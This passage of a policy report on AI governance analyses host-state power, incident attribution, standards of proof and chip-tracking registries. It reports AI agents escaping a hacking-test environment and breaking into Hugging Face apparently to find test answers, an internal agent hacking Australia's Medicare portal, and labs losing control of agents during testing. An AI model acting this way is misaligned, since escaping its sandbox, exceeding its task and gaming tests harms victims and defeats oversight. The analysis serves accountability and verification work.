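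The order restricted who could use two finished Anthropic models but didn't stop the company from developing models. The ban on foreign employees must still have disrupted research, and Rozenshtein notes that it might have excluded some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. A government that can impose such restrictions by letter could probably stop a training run the same way, but nobody has tested that.

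It is also unclear what standard Lutnick applied. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) suggests that a government could control a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or control any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's tests count heavily in its favour under the first standard. Under the second, they are irrelevant to whether Fable should be restricted, but the department should then have restricted the other models as well. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to do so, and Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Enforcement can therefore be unequal between two companies in the same host state as well as between states.

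America's allies had no part in the decision. Losing the models weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and American institutions were the first to get Mythos back. The European Commission responded that the affair underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, as The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported.

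### The Medicare breach

While Anthropic's models were offline, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine for an internal company test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

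Australia learned of this 83 days later. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not report it until 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

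Australia was responsible for some of the failure, because a better-run agency could have detected the breach without any power over OpenAI. The portal was an old system on the government's network, and nobody had noticed the intrusion in almost twelve weeks. Staff didn't see OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

Detecting the breach would not have told Australia who was responsible, and even after OpenAI confessed, the government could do little. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The breach was minor, which probably explains some of this restraint.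 But if OpenAI's offices had been in Canberra, investigators could have asked a judge for a warrant to read the agent's logs instead of depending on the company for its side of the evidence.

The US government shut down Fable worldwide three days after its release over something the model might help attackers do. Australia, by contrast, received only an email after an actual intrusion into a government server.

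In November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents, and a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell the victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The law's scope will matter, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it.

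Australia does have some leverage. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in what would be some of the country's largest data centres, and that the projects were still waiting for government clearance in September. Planning officials could attach conditions to that clearance. The data centres would also make Australia a host state for whatever the companies ran there.

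### European fines and American tariffs

When the EU fines a foreign developer or orders a model off its market, the developer's host state can retaliate.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules. It named SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital competition rules. The next day President Trump announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

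American officials regard retaliation against EU rules as a defence against discrimination. They argue that European firms sell freely in the US while the EU writes rules that fall mostly on American ones. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes this argument in detail and presents retaliation as a last step if talks fail. The Commission replies that the rules apply to any company of sufficient size. Both descriptions can be accurate, because most companies of that size are American.

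The sums favour the US. European companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to American buyers, so one extra percentage point of tariff would come to about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. That is more than five times the Google fine, which was close to the maximum AI Act fine for a developer with $30 billion in turnover. Carmakers and machine builders, which have no part in the dispute, would bear much of the cost. American importers would also pay some of it, which limits how far Washington can go.

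The threats seem to have had some effect. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* relays a *Financial Times* report that the threats had shaped the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months and divided its officials over how firmly to apply the rules. The Commission's top competition official, Anthony Whelan, denied that political pressure had kept it from opening cases. Both accounts can be true if officials still open cases but think harder about timing and severity. Even modest caution lowers both the chance of a fine (p) and its likely size (F) in the deterrence condition p × F > G.

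The pressure may also be weakening. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* summarises a late-November Politico report that many European governments had become less wary of a clash after Trump's party lost the midterm elections, and because much of what they feared had already happened. An American investigation of "digital discrimination" was still to come. The new tariffs Washington proposed on 25 November concern excess manufacturing capacity, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), so they aren't a penalty for the fines. However, European negotiators are unlikely to treat the two disputes as separate.

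None of these disputes concerned the AI Act. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first real test of whether the Commission will enforce the Act against the US government's wishes.

### The argument from host-state power

These cases suggest a pessimistic argument about any international regime for AI development:

1. Only host states can stop the development of a dangerous model.
2. Host states gain from development, in revenue and in military strength.
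3. So a regime binds developers only as far as host states wish, and they will wish for less than other countries need.

The first half of the conclusion needs only the first premise. The second premise is meant to show that host states won't want much enforcement. The argument also assumes that other countries can't change what host states want, and this assumption matters most.

#### Inputs

The first premise is too strong. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. Chinese developers have had fewer and weaker chips as a result. The Netherlands has therefore slowed China's several frontier developers, though it has none of comparable size itself.

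But the Dutch did this at the urging of the United States, which has some control over where ASML's machines are sold because they contain American components. The Netherlands would find it much harder to use the same leverage against American developers. Taiwan could in principle stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips, but it relies on the United States for arms against a possible Chinese invasion. A supplier state often needs the approval of one host state or the other to use its leverage.

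Supply-chain leverage is also slow. A developer that already has a million H100-equivalents could do 33 of the 96-day training runs described earlier at the same time without buying another chip. The target also looks for substitutes. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips and promoted domestic ones, so the US now has less to withhold than it otherwise would. Suppliers can reduce a developer's growth over several years, which is useful for a slowdown but can't stop a training run that will finish within months.

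#### Markets

A market state can't stop development directly, but it can make a developer choose between obeying a rule and losing the market. The developer will obey if obeying costs less.

Suppose a developer sells $30 billion a year worldwide, with 20% of it in the EU ($6 billion) and 2% in Australia ($600 million). A rule that requires outside tests and incident reports costs it $100 million a year. Both markets are worth more than that, so even Australia could probably impose the rule by itself. Now suppose the rule requires a six-month pause in training, and the developer expects to lose a quarter of its worldwide sales, or $7.5 billion, to rivals that don't pause. That is more than its EU sales, so it would rather leave the EU market. If ten countries with markets the size of Australia's joined the EU in requiring the pause, together they would control access to $12 billion of sales,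 and pausing would be cheaper than leaving.

These figures are invented and use sales rather than profit, but the pattern should be fairly general. Market power is enough to enforce duties that cost companies little, but it is much less reliable for enforcing a halt to development. If a company believes that the first developer of superintelligence will earn far more than today's sales, no market will be large enough for the threat of exclusion to stop it. The threat also has to be credible, and a state that closes its market deprives its own businesses and hospitals of the model. In June, Europe experienced the effects of losing access to a model.

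#### Deployment

Many harms depend on how companies use a model, and the local government is in a better position to regulate that use. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call countries without frontier developers "deployer states" and argue that these states can enforce rules on the businesses that adapt and use models, because those businesses are local, numerous and mostly small. A regulator can fine them without help from abroad, and firms that obey have a reason to report competitors that don't.

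That works for a bank that uses a model to assess loans. It works less well when the developer deals directly with the public, as Anthropic did with Fable, which by the company's account had hundreds of millions of users. It would not have helped in the Medicare case, because no local business stood between OpenAI's agent and the government's server. Hacker and colleagues accept that regulating developers remains much harder. They propose that deployer states cooperate in the bodies that write technical standards, where each country usually has one vote. If the EU then treats a standard as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, American and Chinese companies have a reason to follow it. Countries outside the EU could therefore influence a rule that the EU can enforce because companies want access to its market.

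#### What host states gain

Host states can restrain AI development even though they gain from it. The US government took its country's best public model offline and accepted the damage to one of its most valuable companies. China also restricts its own developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's American business. Both governments have used export law to keep control of software.

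Each government restrains its developers for its own reasons. Lutnick acted on American national security grounds, and much of China's system concerns political content. China's 2023 rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Neither government's controls would have protected Australia's Medicare portal. Other countries can count on a host state mainly when both fear the same thing, such as criminals stealing a model's weights or an agent that its developer can't control.

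A host state also has much less power over open-weight models. Beijing could presumably close the online services of DeepSeek or Moonshot as quickly as Washington closed Fable, but people abroad could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

#### Changing what host states want

The two main host states, the US and China, can put pressure on each other. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips. In October 2025 China announced that foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, which threatened chipmakers everywhere. The next month China suspended the rule under a trade truce, and the US suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to many more Chinese-owned companies. Each state's leverage was evidently strong enough to win a concession, but neither could have made the other stop training models.

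That makes the argument's conclusion harsher in one respect, because neither government will want to stop alone and a halt therefore needs the consent of both. But the conclusion is also less fixed than the argument implies, because what a host state wants depends partly on what it would lose by refusing.

Smaller countries have begun to organise. On 21 September 2026 Australia joined more than 20 others, including Singapore, in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The statement does not yet commit any country to closing its market or withholding parts. A coalition would combine its members' sales, as in the example above, and make it harder for Washington or Beijing to punish one country for enforcing a common rule. But it would be fragile, because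 either government could offer any member a private exemption from tariffs or early access to a new model in return for leaving.

Such a coalition should start by requiring developers to report incidents promptly and give outside testers access. These duties would be a small burden on developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already said they would accept the reporting duty. If a duty with New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from when OpenAI's team recorded it, Australia would have known by 15 August.

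## What attribution means and how certain it must be

Australia learned of the Medicare breach and who was behind it from the same email. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face learned of the attack and who was behind it separately.

On 9 July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the test answers. No person had told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July and correctly described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and its own AI tools had reconstructed the attack within hours, but it didn't know which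 model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions, and both guesses were wrong.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

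Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said the company suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated. Cameron objects in *The five-day gap* that suspicion is not attribution, and confirmation came only from OpenAI's own investigation. The delay mattered because a victim's duties to notify clients, insurers and regulators can depend on who attacked it. Hugging Face had to make decisions about notification while it believed the attackers were criminals.

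### Attribution, causation, liability and blame

Hugging Face detected a breach but had not attributed it. Anthropic already held the evidence of who was responsible for a separate set of breaches, but nobody had detected them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had noticed nothing.

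Verification can also succeed without attribution. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips doing undeclared work has shown that the data centre's declaration is false, but still has to find out whose work it is.

Causation concerns which events produced the harm, and there are usually several. OpenAI's reduced safeguards helped cause the intrusion, as did a flaw in another company's software and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, but nobody would attribute the intrusion to Hugging Face because of those weaknesses. Causation may become harder to establish as AI systems make more of the decisions. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines the rules on when a civilian takes a direct part in a war. These rules assume that people make the decisions leading from an act to the harm. Under them, a civilian who deployed an AI system that planned and carried out its own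 attacks would count as an indirect participant, in the same class as a weapons worker, even if everyone knew who had deployed it.

Liability is a consequence the law imposes on someone, while blame is a moral judgment that people can divide however they find convincing. After 21 July nobody seriously disputed whose models had attacked Hugging Face, but commentators still disagreed about whether to call the attack rogue AI or human hubris. No court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

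### Four levels of attribution

An investigator can attribute an activity at four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | Question | Marlow's unlicensed training run | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or model | Which chips or which model did it? | Rented chips in country B | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model |
| Operator | Who was running them? | On paper, the subsidiary in country C | OpenAI staff conducting a test |
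| Controlling company | Who controls the operator? | Marlow, if the leaked emails are genuine | OpenAI |
| State | Does the conduct count as a state's? | No evidence that it does | No evidence that it does |

Suppose investigators are 95% sure which data centre hosted Marlow's run. If they have the right data centre, they are 85% sure that the subsidiary was the operator, and if that is also right, they are 80% sure that Marlow controls the subsidiary. The chance that all three findings are correct is about 65% (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80). A minister who announces that the government is "95% sure" would be correct about the data centre, but listeners would assume that the figure applied to Marlow.

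Attributing a company's act to a state is often the weakest step. OpenAI being American doesn't make the intrusion an act of the United States. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considers even an attack from a government's own network "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was responsible, since someone else may have taken over the machines.

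Investigators don't have to establish the levels of attribution in order. A genuine email in which Marlow's chief executive orders an unlicensed run would implicate the company before anyone knew which chips it had used.

### The technical, operational and command scheme

In October 2026 Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a different division, for cyber operations that an AI system carries out on behalf of a state. It has three parts:

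- Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. It requires several independent forensic clues that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone.
- Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander that deployed the system, from a documented record of the authorisation.
- Command attribution requires that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent unlawful ones.

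Malik and colleagues stress that a finding on one part of attribution does not imply a finding on another, and their cases support this. They rate the technical evidence as strong for Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and as settled for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. They rate it as weak for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. Neither operational nor command attribution succeeds on the public record in any of the three cases. They nevertheless describe legal attribution as resolvable, which is hard to reconcile with those results.

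The scheme fits armed forces better than AI companies. Its technical part links the machine directly to the state, but a frontier model usually has a company between it and the state, and often a customer too. Its operational part depends on a document that the suspect holds and has strong reasons to keep secret.

The command part also combines attribution with fault. A commander may have deployed a system without any reason to expect what it did. Malik and colleagues admit that this part is difficult to satisfy, because the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled in 2004 that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough to make a commander criminally responsible. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader, but an AI system may act too quickly to give a commander any warning. It is clearer to first settle who ran the system, then treat what they knew as a question of liability.

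### Standards of proof

An attribution is incomplete without a standard of proof. Civil courts mostly use the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not, or above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some serious civil cases, such as fraud. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges rarely attach numbers to the two higher standards, but when researchers have asked them to, American judges have typically put them at around 75% and 90% respectively.

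If the evidence made it 65% likely that Marlow was responsible, Marlow would lose an ordinary civil case but win a criminal one. The verdicts would not contradict each other, because a criminal conviction requires greater certainty.

Intelligence agencies use one scale for probability and another for confidence, and people easily confuse them. The American agencies' analytic standards define "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Confidence, which is rated low, moderate or high, describes the quality of an agency's sources and reasoning. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged with low confidence that the covid pandemic was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. A regulator who is told with "high confidence" that a company is responsible should therefore also ask how probable that is.

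An agency may also be almost certain of an accusation because of an intercepted call that it will never let a court hear. Its government can act on that knowledge but can't easily persuade other governments that the accusation isn't just politically motivated.

### How much a positive test proves

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 data centres, of which 1 in 50 is breaking the rules. Its test catches 90% of breaches and gives a false alarm at 5% of the data centres that comply. The test flags 18 of the 20 offenders, but it also flags 49 of the 980 others. Only 18 of the 67 flagged data centres are in breach, so a positive result means a 27% chance of a breach:

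P(breach | positive) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The figure is low because compliant data centres are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Expressing the probability of a breach as odds makes it easier to add further evidence. Before any test, the odds are 1 to 49. A positive result is 18 times as likely from an offender as from a compliant data centre (0.90 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18, giving 18 to 49. A second, independent positive multiplies them by 18 again, giving 324 to 49, or an 87% chance of a breach. A third independent positive would raise that chance above 99%.

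The starting odds matter as much as the test. If a credible tip-off had already raised the chance of a breach to 1 in 5, a single positive result would raise it to 82%. Starting odds also matter when choosing between suspects. In early July an investigator had little reason to suspect that an AI developer's own test was behind an attack like the one on Hugging Face. By August Anthropic had disclosed its three cases, and Meta had said that one of its models hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). An investigator who finds similar traces now should include AI developers among the suspects from the start.

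### When the probability is high enough to act

A regulator with one positive result has to decide whether 27% is enough. Let p be the probability of a breach, C(false) the cost of acting against a party that has done nothing wrong, and C(missed) the cost of leaving a real breach alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(missed). Acting is cheaper when

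p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed))

The 96-day training run described earlier cost about $138 million in chip rental, so halting it for two weeks would waste about $20 million if the developer was innocent. Suppose a breach carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and a halt would prevent this expected harm of $100 million. A halt is then worthwhile if the probability of a breach is above 20 / (20 + 100), or 17%, and one positive test is enough to reach that. If closing the data centre for good would cost an innocent owner $1 billion and prevent the same $100 million of harm, the threshold is 91%, which even two independent positive tests don't reach.

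C(missed) should include only the harm that the action would prevent. A written question might cost the two sides $100,000 in total and prevent $1 million of harm, a hundredth of the expected harm. The threshold for sending one is then 9%, so the inspectorate should question every data centre with a positive result, but not all 1,000 data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose a similar escalation when evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors would first request clarification, then move to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a precautionary pause. The prospect of an expensive investigation also gives developers a reason to keep their records in order. Partial penalties are another option, meant to stop a party from building up a serious violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

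The legal standards fit the same formula. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance-of-probabilities standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio gives a threshold of 91%, close to the judges' figure for reasonable doubt.

The formula is easy to abuse. An official who entered the full $1 trillion, without multiplying by the small chance of an accident, would get a threshold of 0.002% for the halt and could justify stopping every data centre without testing any. The developer pays for a mistaken halt, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed breach, so each will argue for a different threshold and have figures to support it. Rival states could also lose the cooperation that inspections depend on after a false accusation, and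 it is very hard to put a dollar value on that loss.

### Why independence is the weak point

The rise from 27% to 87% depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If one test measures a data centre's power use and the other measures traffic between its chips, a compliant data centre running large scientific simulations might set off both.

If half of the false alarms have a cause that always triggers both tests, about 26 of the 49 wrongly flagged data centres will fail the second test, compared with two or three if the tests were independent. About 16 real offenders will fail it too. The chance of a breach after two positives is then 39%, less than half of what the inspectorate thinks it is. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 27% however many times the inspectors run it.

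Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, but some of these could easily fail together. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, for instance, both rely on the same employees. If those employees are loyal to the company or afraid of their government, both layers may fail to reveal a violation.

A clever offender will also try to plant several clues that point to the same wrong culprit. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that resembled a North Korean group's work in several ways. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged part of the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

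This is a problem for the converging clues that Malik and colleagues require. Their evidence for NotPetya includes a password-stealing tool, which adds little because anyone can download it, and links to earlier Russian operations, which add much more. AI may make such clues even less useful. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI agents could converge on the same techniques and lose the habits that used to distinguish them. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, but they all came from the same agents, so the later events added little to the earlier evidence about who was responsible.

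### Rented chips

Suppose a compute provider rents chips to a tenant that trains a model without the required licence. The provider owns the machines and pays the electricity bill, so evidence from the machines points to the provider. But the tenant is the operator, and the unlicensed run is the tenant's breach.

The provider may have committed its own breach if the law required it to check its customers or report large runs. Investigators should treat that breach as a separate activity and attribute it separately, so that they don't confuse a provider deceived by a customer with one that helped the customer hide.

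The provider is also the main source of evidence about who the tenant is. The contract, invoices and access logs may all name the same tenant, but they all come from the provider, which has a strong interest in the tenant being somebody else. Bank payment records would therefore do more to confirm the tenant's identity than another document from the provider.

### Stolen weights

If a thief copies a developer's weights and uses the model in an attack, even perfectly identifying the model will lead investigators to the developer, who is a victim. Identifying a model narrows the list of possible operators more when fewer people have access to it. If Hugging Face had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the attacker could still have been any of OpenAI's customers. If it had recognised the unreleased model, it could have narrowed the suspects to OpenAI, anyone OpenAI had given access, and a thief.

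A guilty developer has a reason to claim theft. The claim is much more believable if the developer reported the theft before anyone accused it. Signs of a break-in on its network would also support the claim, especially if an outside security firm found them. If the theft was real, the developer may still be responsible for poor security, but that is a different breach from carrying out the attack.

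### An intrusion nobody ordered

OpenAI's admission is good evidence of whose models attacked Hugging Face, because companies rarely admit to wrongdoing they had no part in. Its account of why the models did it deserves more suspicion, since an accident is much less damaging to OpenAI than an attack someone ordered.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that when an AI system may be out of control, investigators have to ask what is causing its behaviour as well as who is behind it. The cause might be a model pursuing the wrong goal, a person who has taken over the system, normal operation in unusual conditions, or a company staging the behaviour for commercial reasons. Investigators need the models' logs and the instructions they received to tell these apart, and OpenAI held most of this material. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what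 the models had done, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess their behaviour. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

Even if the accident explanation is right, OpenAI's staff were the operators. They chose the models, reduced the safeguards and started the test, even though the models picked the target. An operator is whoever runs a system, whatever they meant it to do. Without that rule, an attack by an autonomous agent would have no operator, and developers would have a reason to supervise their agents less.

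*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes state responsibility in much the same way. If a country's armed forces deploy an autonomous system, the resulting acts count as the country's whether a person or a machine performed them, but holding any individual responsible becomes much harder. The same seems true of OpenAI. The company's identity is settled, but it is unclear which employee, if any, acted unlawfully.

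California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The two sides disagree about what OpenAI knew and whether its precautions were adequate, but not about whose models were involved.

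The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on the number of violations. Bonta says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, California doesn't know how many violations to sue for, even though it knows which company to sue.

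## Tracing AI chips and data centres to their owners

OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer hiding an unlicensed training run is unlikely to identify itself, so investigators need evidence they can gather without its help. They usually start with hardware, because a large run needs thousands of chips that very few companies can make, housed in a building that is hard to conceal.

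The supply of AI chips depends on TSMC, which makes nearly all the processors, and on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the industry mostly through public sources, covers 96 data centres in its database, *Data centers*. Their combined capacity is 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw more than 1 gigawatt for its computers alone.

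*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so no single site has to be very large. But every advanced chip is made in one of a few factories, whoever buys it later.

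### A chip registry, step by step

No complete registry of AI chips exists yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry of chip locations. Tracing one of the 30,000 chips that Marlow's subsidiary rented in country B shows what such a registry would prove.

TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors on silicon wafers, a few dozen to a wafer. Its production records show how many wafers it made for Nvidia, which sets an upper limit on the number of working processors, since some on a wafer fail. The records show who ordered the processors, but not who will end up with them.

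Packaging joins the processor to its memory. After testing, the finished chip has a serial number and its own secret cryptographic key, so this is the natural point to open its registry entry. Memory shipments also provide a check on the factory's count. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so if the memory makers shipped six million stacks for H100s and the registry lists one million of the chips, up to 200,000 are unregistered.

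Nvidia often sells to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final customer. Nvidia's invoice then proves only that the assembler bought the chip, so investigators need the assembler's invoice to learn who bought the server. Even that invoice may not show who ends up with the chips. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on to China. The importing company disappears afterwards, so a registry that recorded only the sale would show a lawful purchase by a company that no longer exists.

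The next entry comes when the compute provider in B installs the server and reports the serial numbers. An inspector who checks those numbers against the machines can establish where the chip is and who has it, but not necessarily who owns it. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, outside investors own part of some developers' data centres, and a company may also pledge chips it owns as security for a loan. The registry therefore needs separate entries for the owner, the company running the building and the location.

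Resale is harder to record because it happens under a private contract, which both parties may prefer not to disclose. The problem is manageable for car registries because it is illegal to drive an unregistered car. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose something similar for chips next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, which would give buyers a strong reason to report their purchases.

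The registry's last entry for a chip records that it has been scrapped. If 5% of 20 million chips failed each year, a million would leave the registry this way. A dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and sell them, so the registry should require owners to return broken chips to their maker or destroy them in front of an inspector.

If everyone reported honestly, the registry would list the compute provider in B as the owner of all 30,000 chips. Marlow would not appear in it, so linking the chips to Marlow would require other evidence, such as identity checks on the provider's customers.

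### How much of the world's compute has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to estimate how much of this tracing is possible without a registry. They report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to customers in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had found the buildings that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

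The "chips" in these figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips without tracing serial numbers to buildings. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with the revenue that chipmakers report and divides it among their customers, mostly using analysts' estimates. The figure for Microsoft's holdings, for example, is based on estimates that it accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The method is good at showing who owns most of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%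 of it at the end of 2025. But the method can't identify who owns the chips in a particular building.

Epoch AI has since located far more data centres. Its *Methodology* for the data-centre database estimates that the database covered 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is about three times the earlier share. The ownership total is also out of date because it ends in December 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

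Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none came from Nvidia's largest customers. If so, most of the smuggled chips would be among the 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners, and they would make up between 9% and 48% of that group.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, because Marlow's run needed only 30,000 chips. The untraced chips are probably spread among many owners, but the ownership data aren't enough to confirm it.

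### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Epoch's analysts search satellite images for cooling equipment outside a building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The analysts can also estimate how much computing goes on inside from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

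Small sites lack these features. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection is much worse for smaller ones. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run, assuming, as before, that chips achieve 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
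|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

A 10 MW detection limit works fairly well for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since a site with 1,000 chips could go undetected but would take eight years to reach it. The limit works less well for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which the same site could reach in under ten months. Ten such sites working together could in principle reach 10²⁶ in the same time, although the slow connections between them would waste some of their capacity.

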